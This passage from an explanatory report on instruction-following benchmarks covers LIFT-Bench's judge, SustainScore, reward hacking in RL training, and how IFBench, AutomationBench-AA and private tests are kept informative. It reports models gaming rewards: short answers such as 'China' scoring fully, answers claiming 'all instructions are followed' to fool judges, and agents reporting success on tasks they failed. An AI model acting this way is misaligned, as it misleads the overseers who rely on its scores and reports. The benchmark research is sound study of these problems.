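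Conflicts between constraints may explain part of it. One document can contain both a German section and a section full of English keywords, but when both constraints cover the whole document, they apply to the same text. Kimi K3's 0.84 suggests that most of the constraints can still be met together, so models probably also differ in how well they follow a rule throughout a document.

Section-level constraints also let researchers measure whether instructions for one section interfere with another. Goldstein and colleagues compared sections with the same number of constraints while adding constraints to the rest of the document. With each increase, GPT-5.5's section score fell by about 1.5 per cent and GPT-5 nano's by 5.5 per cent. In MOSAIC, Purpura and colleagues measure compliance by constraint, pair and position, but they cannot make this comparison because each of their constraints applies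 to the whole text.

### What the judge misses

People labelled 305 of the judge's decisions, using the same section and requirement the judge had seen. They considered the requirement met in 227 cases and broken in 78. The judge accepted 221 of the 227, but also accepted 45 of the 78. Its F1 score is therefore 0.90 for met requirements and 0.56 for broken ones, which average to the 0.73 that Goldstein and colleagues report.

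With these error rates, the judge would record

recorded share = 0.58 + 0.40 × true share

for the requirements it grades. Two models 10 points apart on those requirements would appear only 4 points apart, and GPT-5.5's score of 0.96 doesn't mean that people would accept 96 per cent of its work. The formula is only a rough guide, because the researchers chose the cases partly by an earlier judge's verdicts. Filler is also probably easier to reject than the near misses that real models write.

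When the judge was given the full request and the whole document, it accepted 292 of the 305 cases and its F1 score fell sharply to 0.54. This is a good reason to attach requirements to sections, even if a benchmark maker doesn't want to compare them with document-wide ones. Lenient judging is also unlikely to have caused the low document-wide scores, since it would have raised them.

### Training on the joint score

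AI21 Labs also released LIFT-Train, a set of 34,258 training tasks from the same generator on topics that the benchmark does not use. LIFT-Bench's scoring formula serves as the reward. Goldstein and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B for 180 steps each, one on LIFT-Train and the other on IFTrain, the constraints that Pyatkin and colleagues wrote for training.

| Benchmark | Before, per cent | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
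|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench (English) | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

LIFT-Train added 39.9 points on LIFT-Bench and at most 1.1 on any other test. A joint score therefore does not protect a benchmark from training for the test. Some of the gain may come from the model learning what the judge accepts, since the reward used the benchmark's own scoring method. On AdvancedIF, IFTrain lowered the score by 1.8 points and LIFT-Train raised it by 0.9. With 1,645 conversations, the standard error of one score is about 1.2 points, so either change could be due to chance.

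The evidence on reward hacking is much stronger. During training on IFTrain, the median answer to a set of validation prompts shrank from 114 words to 28.5 at step 180 and 18 at step 390. By then, 38 per cent of answers had fewer than 30 words and still scored at least 0.8. When one prompt asked for a chapter of an alternative history of China's 1911 revolution in which no word appeared more than four times, the model answered "China" and received the full reward.

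With LIFT-Train, the median stayed between 389 and 534 words, and no answer under 30 words scored that high. This comparison favours LIFT-Train, because a document with an outline can hardly be under 30 words. But the researchers also trained a copy on only the tasks without outlines, which resemble IFTrain's prompts, and its answers did not collapse either. The IFTrain run used the checkers alone, without the reward model that Pyatkin and colleagues recommend adding, so the experiment does not show that LIFT-Train works better than their remedy.

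### When constraints get in the way of the task

A joint score can show that a model failed the main task, but not whether it would have succeeded without the constraints. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), the Tsinghua University group behind AGENTIF, devised SustainScore to test this in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*. They gave each model problems without constraints and kept the ones it solved. From each correct answer, they derived five constraints that the answer already met, one each for method, length, style, keywords and structure. For example, if the answer had 19 sentences, the length constraint might require at least 18. They then added all five constraints to the problem and gave it to the model again.

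SustainScore = problems solved both times / problems solved the first time

A score of 100 per cent means that adding the constraints did not make the model worse at the task. The model had already written an answer that solved the problem and met every constraint, so a lower score can't mean that it was unable to do both. In a manual check, 195 of 200 constraints fit the original answers.

The table gives the scores of five of the 21 models. Multi-hop questions require combining several facts.

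| Model | IFEval, per cent | Mathematics | Multi-hop questions | Code | Average SustainScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.5 | 96.7 | 85.0 | 92.6 | 91.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 92.5 | 94.8 | 77.4 | 90.1 | 87.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 90.9 | 94.3 | 83.6 | 50.8 | 76.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5 | 87.2 | 69.8 | 55.6 | 70.8 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 90.5 | 89.9 | 66.5 | 38.2 | 64.9 |

Every model, including those with high IFEval scores, failed some tasks it had previously solved. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked how many crabs three people owned in total, and had to answer in at least 18 sentences without using the word "metal". It correctly worked out 40, 36 and 46, but gave the total as 86 instead of 122.

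Some of these losses have little to do with constraints. When the researchers reworded the mathematics problems at greater length without adding constraints, six models kept 94.6 per cent of their successes on average, compared with 89.4 per cent when constraints were added. About half of the loss in mathematics may therefore come from changing the prompt at all. Qi and colleagues call the effect of rewording negligible, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

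Losses in code also occur when a constraint leads the model to break a requirement of the original task. One task specified a function named "are_intervals_intersecting", and an added constraint asked for function or variable names that included "close". Gemini 2.5 Flash renamed the function "are_close_intervals_intersecting", so the solution failed even though its logic was right. The model could have kept the required name and put "close" in a variable, but the constraint made the mistake easy to make. Among the smaller models, keyword constraints hurt code performance more than any other type.

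SustainScore also has the opposite weakness to IFEval, since a model that ignores every constraint can score 100 per cent. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, trained by reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, kept 95.8 per cent of its successes in mathematics but scored only 52.8 on IFEval. It may have kept its accuracy partly because it mostly ignored the constraints, so a tester needs both figures. In a separate experiment with eight models and 1 to 16 required keywords, the models met more than 94 per cent of the constraints on average but solved only 84 per cent of the problems.

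Qi and colleagues suggest that models fail because they concentrate too much on the constraints. They examined attention, the numerical weights with which a model draws on earlier tokens as it writes the next one. At each step they found the smallest group of tokens that received half of the attention, and calculated

constraint attention = constraints' share of that group / constraints' share of all tokens

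In seven models, failed answers had higher values than successful ones, and the gap widened towards the end. This is suggestive, but a model that is already failing to solve a problem might focus on the constraints as a result.

*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) offers another explanation, that formatting and reasoning compete when a problem is near the limit of what the model can do. On hard mathematics problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89 per cent with or without a detailed JSON format. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7 to 52.5 per cent with the format, largely because it ran out of space to finish its answers. GPT-4o mini lost 28 points even when it had enough space.

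The size of the effect depends on the set-up. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, found losses in all six open models they tested, but little or none in Haiku 4.5 and two other recent commercial models. Both studies recovered most of the lost accuracy by letting a model solve the problem first and format the answer afterwards. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues had similar success with banned words. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote freely and then revised, its responses kept 96 per cent of their original length, compared with 49 per cent in a single attempt. So the models could do the task and meet the constraint, but often failed to do both at once. Merely telling a model to think before answering did not help in experiments by Qi and colleagues.

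### What a joint score costs

A joint score depends on knowledge as well as instruction-following, since a model that leaves out the championships' origins may lack the facts. A tester can reduce this problem by supplying the facts in the prompt, or by using only tasks the model has already solved, as SustainScore does. It also helps to report separately the shares of answers that meet both the main task and the constraints, only the main task, only the constraints, and neither. The boiler reply meets only the constraints, and a good explanation that is three words too long meets only the main task.

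The combined score can still be closer to what users want. *SWE-IF* (2025) points out that programmers' rankings of coding models correlate weakly or even negatively with scores for working code, and argues for also testing whether models follow instructions.

The other main drawback is the judge, because a model in training can learn to fool it. When He and colleagues trained models with rubrics like those of AdvancedIF, some answers began to include claims such as "all instructions are followed". They solved the problem by adding two criteria that had the judge check for such tricks. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) notes that a trick can spread only if the model happens to try it and the judge rewards it. Developers may therefore be able to find some tricks before training starts.

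Stronger judges reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions, with a weak or a strong judge supplying the rewards. They tracked the criteria that the judge had begun to mark as met, and measured the share that a panel of three stronger judges unanimously rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent with the weak judge and stayed between 15 and 21 per cent with the strong one.

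Even after medical training with the strong judge, the panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 per cent of prompts when it judged without the rubric, though it preferred the trained model's on 85.8 per cent when it used the rubric. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and very little penalised errors.

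LIFT's content requirements mostly ask a section to discuss or explain something. A model that games such requirements is likely to write too much, so the absence of very short answers after training on LIFT-Train is only partly reassuring.

Replacing the list of requirements with one overall mark would not solve this. When Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues had a judge rate Llama 3.1 8B's answers one at a time, banning words seemed to lower quality by only 3.5 per cent. When the same judge compared each answer with the unconstrained one, the comparisons showed a 23 per cent loss in comprehensiveness. A tester who suspects that a model has learned to please the judge can have judges not used in training compare the model's answers from before and after that training, without showing them the rubric.

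## Keeping a benchmark informative as models improve

Artificial Analysis added IFBench to its Intelligence Index in August 2025 and removed it ten months later because the test no longer separated the leading models well enough. Most tests in the Index saturate sooner, within about six months, Jackson told Ai2. Lambert (2026) argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that raising scores is expensive, but that how to do it is much clearer than how to create meaningful tests.

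A maintainer whose test is wearing out has six main options, and can combine them.

| Option | What it helps against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the items private | Training on the items | Outsiders cannot check the test |
| Replace items on a schedule | Leaks of older items | Scores from different dates stop matching |
| Generate items with a program | Leaks, at little cost per item | New items may repeat old constraint types |
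| Make the test harder as models succeed | Saturation | Longer tests and a shifting scale |
| Limit the scores that developers see | Choosing versions by luck | Honest developers learn less |
| Retire the test | A ranking that misleads | A later decline in the skill may go unnoticed |

### How IFBench left the Index

IFBench has always had a small weight in the Index. Version 4.0, from January 2026, gave a quarter of its weight to general ability. According to VentureBeat, the two parts of AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, made up 6.25 per cent each. That left 12.5 per cent for IFBench and a test on long documents, or 6.25 per cent each if they shared it equally. At that weight, trailing its rivals by 15 points or more on IFBench lowered Claude Opus 4.7's Index score by only about one point.

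On 11 May, Ai2 wrote that IFBench had not saturated. Jackson said one reason was its wide range of constraints, which developers find harder to improve on than a narrow skill. On 16 June, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.1 and removed IFBench "due to saturation".

New models had come out in those five weeks, including Claude Fable 5, but the two statements may also rest on different ideas of saturation. The five highest scores that Ai2 listed in May ran from 77.1 to 82.9 per cent. Akhtar and colleagues' formula counts the 294 prompts as about 17 and gives these scores a saturation index of 0.83, well into the saturated range, which means the best models are close together. With all 294 prompts in the formula, the index is 0.04, and the same models are clearly separated. The test also still set the Claude models apart from the rest, which was useful to anyone choosing between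 developers.

The table shows how the Index changed from the addition of IFBench to version 5.0.1, based on the version history in Artificial Analysis' methodology. The last column gives the total weight of tests with private questions or answers.

| Version | Start | Main changes | Private, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | August 2025 | Added IFBench; dropped MATH-500 | – |
| 3.0 | September 2025 | Added two tests of agents | – |
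| 4.0 | January 2026 | Added office work, factual knowledge and research physics; dropped MMLU-Pro and two others | – |
| 4.1 | June 2026 | Dropped IFBench; made the agent tests harder | 18 |
| 4.2 | September 2026 | Added AA-Briefcase (long office projects) and GDP.pdf (long documents); dropped GPQA Diamond | 40 |
| 4.3 | September 2026 | Added AutomationBench-AA; replaced a terminal test with a harder version | 45 |
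| 5.0 | October 2026 | Added FrontierCode 2.0 (coding) and Terminal-Bench-Science; dropped three tests | 60 |
| 5.0.1 | November 2026 | Regraded the physics test | 60 |

Although IFBench is no longer in the Index, Artificial Analysis still runs it on new models and publishes the results separately. This is an inexpensive way to notice if a new model gets worse at following constraints, but developers have less reason to work on a test that no longer affects the headline score.

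### What happens to old scores

Replacing an index's tests makes it more informative about current models but less informative about progress. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 63 on version 4.1.1 of its index in August 2026 and 51 on version 4.3 about a month later. The tests had become harder, but a reader who compared only the two scores would conclude that the model had become much worse.

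New tests can also change the gap between models' scores. In its announcement of version 5, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 12 points behind the leader, up from 3 under version 4.3. The choice of subjects and the difficulty of the tasks probably widened the gap more than the use of private tests, which can expose models trained for public ones. The gap was widest on HLE-Diamond, a set of expert questions, and Terminal-Bench-Science, both of which are public.

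Smaller fixes can also change scores. Version 4.1.1 replaced the models that graded three of the tests and updated another test. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, but one rose by 2.7. The effect of changing the judge can be larger on a single test. Xu and colleagues found that a different judge shifted a model's score on ComplexIF's rubric tasks by 5 to 9 points, though the ranking hardly changed. When a company withdraws a judge model, a benchmark's maintainer should therefore regrade stored answers with the replacement before adding new results to the same table.

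Keeping a benchmark stable can also make it less informative. Artificial Analysis (2026) held back updates during several major launches in 2026 to keep the Index stable, then issued version 4.2 early because models were improving quickly. GPQA Diamond remained in the Index during the delay, until Artificial Analysis retired it as saturated.

One solution is to publish two numbers. With version 5, Artificial Analysis also launched a Progress Index meant to track models on one continuous scale. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes it as an estimate from item response theory, a method that testing organisations developed to compare people who sat different exams. A common form of the method is

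P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. If some models have taken both the old test and the new one, their results show how much harder the new items are. A model that took only the new test can then have a place on the same scale. The website *llm benchmarks* describes a similar measure from the research group Epoch AI, which combines 37 benchmarks and fixes its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

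The formula represents each model's ability with a single number. That works for an index of general progress, but not for instruction following if scores depend on the developer's choices, as IFBench scores seemed to in May. A model that is strong at physics but often misses word limits would score somewhere in between.

### What a private test protects

Artificial Analysis said it added private tests to prevent gaming. Secrecy can keep test items out of training data, but how much a maintainer has to hide depends on the kind of test. In mathematics or physics, hiding the answers can be enough, as in the first version of the physics test CritPt. IFBench's prompts have no fixed answers to hide. Anyone who has a prompt can write the checker and start training, so the prompts must stay secret.

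Even when a benchmark's prompts are secret, the maintainer usually has to send them to the developer's servers to test a commercial model. Secrecy then depends on the developer either deleting the prompts or not using them. Models with public weights avoid this problem because a tester can run them on a separate machine.

A private test also does not stop developers from training models on the same kind of task. AutomationBench, from the software company Zapier, has 600 public tasks for research and a separate private set for its leaderboard. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* suggests using the share of checks passed as a reward for developers who use the benchmark for reinforcement learning. Such training may make agents better at office work in general. It may also teach them Zapier's simulated applications and style of task, which could raise the private score without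 the developer seeing a private task.

Secrecy does not prevent saturation either. When Artificial Analysis first published results for its own version, AutomationBench-AA, in July 2026, the best score was 48.6 per cent. By late November it was 79.3 per cent, according to Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA*. If scores keep rising at this rate, the test will be close to its ceiling within a year of launch, even if no tasks have leaked.

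### AutomationBench-AA and rules in agent work

AutomationBench-AA is the test in the Index that most directly combines a job with limits on how to do it. An agent carries out 657 private tasks in finance, personnel, marketing, operations, sales and support, using simulated versions of 40 business applications, such as Gmail and Salesforce. It has to find out for itself which commands each application accepts, and some of the records are irrelevant or misleading. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) reports that a program runs nearly 12,000 checks, about 18 per task, on the final state of the applications.

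Each check is either an objective, which the agent has to make true, or a guardrail, which is true at the start and has to stay true. The guardrails represent business rules. The score for a task is

score = 0 if the agent breaks any guardrail
score = objectives met / all objectives otherwise

Suppose a task is to email only the four customers who owe more than £500. The last column gives the result under Zapier's own rule, which requires every check to pass.

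| What the agent does | Objectives met | Guardrail broken | Artificial Analysis | Zapier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails the right four | 4 of 4 | No | 1 | 1 |
| Emails three of the four | 3 of 4 | No | 0.75 | 0 |
| Emails the four and one who owes £300 | 4 of 4 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Does nothing | 0 of 4 | No | 0 | 0 |

This is a joint score of the main task and its constraints, and unlike LIFT's weighted average it gives no credit for work that breaks a rule. Scoring such work zero is harsh, but a company cannot easily take back an email sent to the wrong customer. Including the objectives in the score also matters. The models with the fewest violations per task are small ones such as Gemma 3 12B, with an average of 0.00, probably because they get very little done.

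The two published figures for each model give a rough idea of how often it breaks a rule. In July, Claude Fable 5 completed 73 per cent of objectives and scored 48.6. If it completed about as many objectives in the tasks where it broke a guardrail as in the others, the share of tasks with a violation was

1 − 48.6/73 ≈ 33 per cent

The same calculation gives 17 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon, which completed 94 per cent of objectives and scored 77.8 in November. On this estimate, newer models finish more of the work and break rules in half as many tasks.

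It is harder to say how much of this is instruction following. An agent that breaks a guardrail by emailing the customer who owes £300 may have ignored the limit, or it may have read an outdated record that put the debt at £600. Completing objectives also depends heavily on other skills. At launch, agents completed about a third of the objectives in finance and about 60 per cent in support and operations, and it seems unlikely that differences in instruction following alone explain the gap.

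The checks also miss some instructions entirely. A program that checks only the applications' final state cannot detect whether the agent asked for approval first, if the request left no trace there. It also does not grade what the agent tells the user. In an analysis that Zapier cites, agents reported success in 72 to 91 per cent of the cases where they had failed, depending on the model.

A tester with access to the private tasks could separate some of these causes by rerunning the failed tasks with small changes. If repeating the rule beside the relevant step prevents the violation, the agent had probably lost track of the rule. If giving the agent the correct records prevents it, the agent was trying to comply but had the facts wrong.

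AutomationBench-AA is a better test than IFBench of whether an agent will respect limits while it works, but it does not replace a test of word limits and formats. It also counts for only 5 per cent of the Index, so a model that raised its score from 78 to 100 would gain about one point overall.

### New items on a schedule

LiveBench, which White, Dooley and colleagues introduced in 2024, relies on new questions more than on secrecy. In its original instruction-following tasks, a model had to summarise, paraphrase or simplify part of a recent Guardian article, or write a story based on it, while meeting constraints of the types in IFEval. The score was the average of prompt-level accuracy and the share of constraints met within each prompt.

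The plan was to replace about a sixth of the benchmark each month and keep new questions private for their first month. A leaked question would therefore help a model for only about half a year. Each release is dated, and the leaderboard compares models on the same release.

Using a new article ensures that a model hasn't seen the exact prompt, but a model trained on IFEval's constraint types would still have an advantage. Maintainers therefore have to replace the constraint types as well as the articles, and people have to invent the new types.

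New questions also make comparisons over time less precise, because models tested at different times no longer answer the same ones. In the earlier IFBench example, a lead had to exceed 4.6 points to be significant. That threshold rises to 5.6 points if the two models share only half their prompts, and to 6.5 if they share none.

That calculation assumes the new prompts are as hard as the old ones. To check this, a maintainer can run a few unchanged models on both sets. Open-weight models are best for this, since the maintainer can keep a copy after the developer stops offering them. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis began using one, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, as the fixed point of its scale for GDPval-AA, the office-work test it had added in version 4.0.

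### Generated items that get harder

A program can produce new items much faster than people. *One Battle After Another* (2025), by Jia and colleagues, describes a framework that generates whole conversations, and uses it to build EvolIF, a benchmark of 150 dialogues. The researchers took the 541 topics of IFEval, removed the constraints by hand, and sorted constraints from earlier benchmarks and their own into 12 groups. A simulated user then adds and changes constraints, switches topics and returns to earlier ones. Three language models from different companies wrote the dialogues, so that the style of one would not favour related models.

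The framework specifies what the user wants separately from how the user words it. A maintainer can therefore reword the same sequence of demands to help keep the difficulty steady between editions. The maintainer would still need to check a new edition's scores against unchanged models, because some wordings are harder to follow than others.

EvolIF ends a conversation when the model fails several turns in a row, and GPT-5 lasted about 19 turns on average. Counting turns has an advantage over counting passes, because the count has no natural upper limit. If a model passes each turn with probability p, fails with probability q = 1 − p, and the conversation ends after m failures in a row, its expected length is

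turns = (1 − qᵐ) / (p × qᵐ)

The table uses m = 3.

| Chance of passing a turn | Expected turns |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 14 |
| 60 per cent | 24 |
| 70 per cent | 51 |
| 80 per cent | 155 |

The dialogue length triples as the pass rate rises from 70 to 80 per cent. Real conversations would be shorter, since the demands accumulate and p falls. Turn counts also vary widely by chance. At a 60 per cent pass rate, the standard deviation is about 22 turns, so an average over 150 dialogues has a standard error of nearly 2. The test also becomes more expensive as models improve, because each success leads to another turn.

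ComplexIF can be made harder more simply, by adding constraints. Its maintainers can also set the number of messages independently, but changing it made no detectable difference. A program discards any task in which the rewording changed a number or a quoted phrase, so the checker still tests what the prompt requires. But the program-checked tasks draw on 54 of IFBench's 58 constraint types, so a model trained on those types would have an advantage on every new task the generator made. LIFT's generator has the same limitation, as the large gain from training on its output showed.

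The requirement that a strong model solve each task also limits how hard ComplexIF can become. A generator can add constraints only until its best available model fails eight times in a row. To make harder tasks, the maintainer needs a better model or another way to prove that a task is possible.

A maintainer can also make a test harder by deleting the easy questions. CritPt v2 has 70 physics questions, and seven leading models solved 30 of them in all five attempts. Version 5 of the Index uses only the other 40. GPT-6 Astra scored 72 per cent on these and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61 per cent. If both models solved all 30 deleted questions, they would score about 84 and 78 per cent on the full set.

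Deleting the easy questions nearly doubles the gap, from 6 points to 11, without adding information about which model is better, because the margin of error grows by the same factor. It does save the cost of running questions that every leading model solves, and the wider gap counts for more in a weighted index. But the shorter test is less informative about weaker models, some of which would have failed the deleted questions.

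### Why feedback wears out a hidden test

A developer can learn from a hidden test without seeing its items, because every published score contains a little information about them. For example, a participant who knows nothing about the subject could submit 100 random lists of answers to a test with 300 hidden yes-or-no questions. Each list would score about 50 per cent, give or take 3 points by chance. The participant could then reverse every list that scored below half and take the majority answer for each question. The combined list would score about 68 per cent, or about 79 per cent if the participant started with 300 lists.

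Developers of language models submit models, not lists of answers, so they cannot do exactly this. But if they repeatedly change a model, check the hidden score and keep each change that raises it, luck adds something to the score each time. These lucky gains accumulate because each version builds on the last, which doesn't happen when developers choose the best of 20 finished versions.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a way to limit the problem in machine-learning competitions. Organisers had often rounded the scores or restricted how often people could submit, without much theory to guide them. The Ladder instead shows a new score only when it clearly beats the participant's previous best:

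```
shown = nothing yet
for each submission:
    score = accuracy on the hidden items
    if this is the first submission, or score > shown + step:
        shown = score rounded to the nearest multiple of step
    display shown
```

Here is an example with 300 items and a step of 2 points.

| Submission | Hidden score | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.3 | 78 |
| 2 | 79.7 | 78 |
| 3 | 80.7 | 80 |
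| 4 | 76.0 | 80 |
| 5 | 81.7 | 80 |

The participant cannot tell that the second submission did slightly better than the first, or that the fourth did worse. The random-list attack depends on such small differences, so it fails. With a step of 2 points, the displayed score can also rise at most 50 times, no matter how many submissions the participant makes, so the participant learns little.

This limit leads to a guarantee. After k submissions to a test of n items, the displayed score is very likely to be close to the true accuracy of the best submission so far, even if the participant uses every displayed score to plan the next attempt. With a suitable step, the error is at most a constant times

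(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

For n = 300 and k = 100, this expression is about 0.33, so the guarantee allows an error of about 33 percentage points before the constant is included, which makes it useless for ranking models. The test would need about 130,000 items to bring the expression down to 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

The guarantee covers the worst case, and Blum and Hardt found that the method worked well on real submissions to a Kaggle competition. Its practical value is modest for a benchmark of 300 prompts, though, because a step of about 4.6 points would hide most lucky gains between similar versions but also a real improvement of 3 points. The method suits a competition in which only each team's best entry matters, whereas an index has to publish a score for every model, including those worse than their predecessors.

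Participants can also get around it by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. An AI developer could similarly submit versions under different names or through partners.

With so few items, limiting how many versions the maintainer scores before a release is more effective. A developer who gets one score per release can't test several versions and pick the one that scores best. Honest developers lose a useful way to find problems early, but they can use a public practice set for that. None of this helps IFBench, because anyone can download its prompts and checkers and run them as often as they like.

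### Open or private

Ai2 argues for openness, saying it let Artificial Analysis implement IFBench faithfully and run it on a wide range of models. Anyone can also see what the test measures and why. Much of what researchers know about these tests' weaknesses supports the argument. Because IFEval's prompts and checkers were public, Dong and colleagues could find a prompt whose checker tested for the opposite of the prompt's instruction. Public prompts and checkers also let Yoon and colleagues show that models pass IFBench with useless answers.

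Private tests contain errors too, and fewer people can find them. When Artificial Analysis revised AA-Omniscience for version 5, it removed saturated questions and corrected ambiguous and wrong ones. Scores on the test's own index fell by 2 points on average. A careful maintainer can therefore repair a private test, but a developer who suspects that a question is wrong usually cannot prove it.

Readers also have to trust whoever holds the items. Zapier wrote the tasks in AutomationBench, and the coding company Cognition wrote FrontierCode, which makes up 15 per cent of the Index. Both companies sell products that use AI models, and outsiders cannot check the private tasks for signs of favouritism. Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself, and the companies' commercial interests do not show that either has favoured anyone. Researchers who want to test a new training method on a benchmark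 with private tasks need its owner to agree to run it.

Developers can train on any prompt once it is published, however carefully the benchmark is run. For AA-Omniscience v1.1, Artificial Analysis dropped the questions it had previously made public and released a new public sample, adjusted so that models perform about the same on it as on the private questions.

With matched sets of this kind, outsiders can inspect the public items, look for faults and run their own experiments. The maintainer can also compare a model's scores on the two sets, because a model that does much better on the public set has probably trained on it. On AutomationBench, which has 600 public and 657 private tasks, a model that completes about 42 per cent of them would need a gap of more than 5.5 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The maintainer would first have to check that the two sets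 were equally hard for models from before the release. The comparison would not detect that a developer had trained a model on the same type of task, since that raises both scores.

Outside researchers still cannot check scores on hidden items. A maintainer can partly solve this by publishing the items after retiring them from the test, along with each model's stored answers. Other researchers can then rerun the checkers, count the faulty prompts and see whether the published ranking was right.
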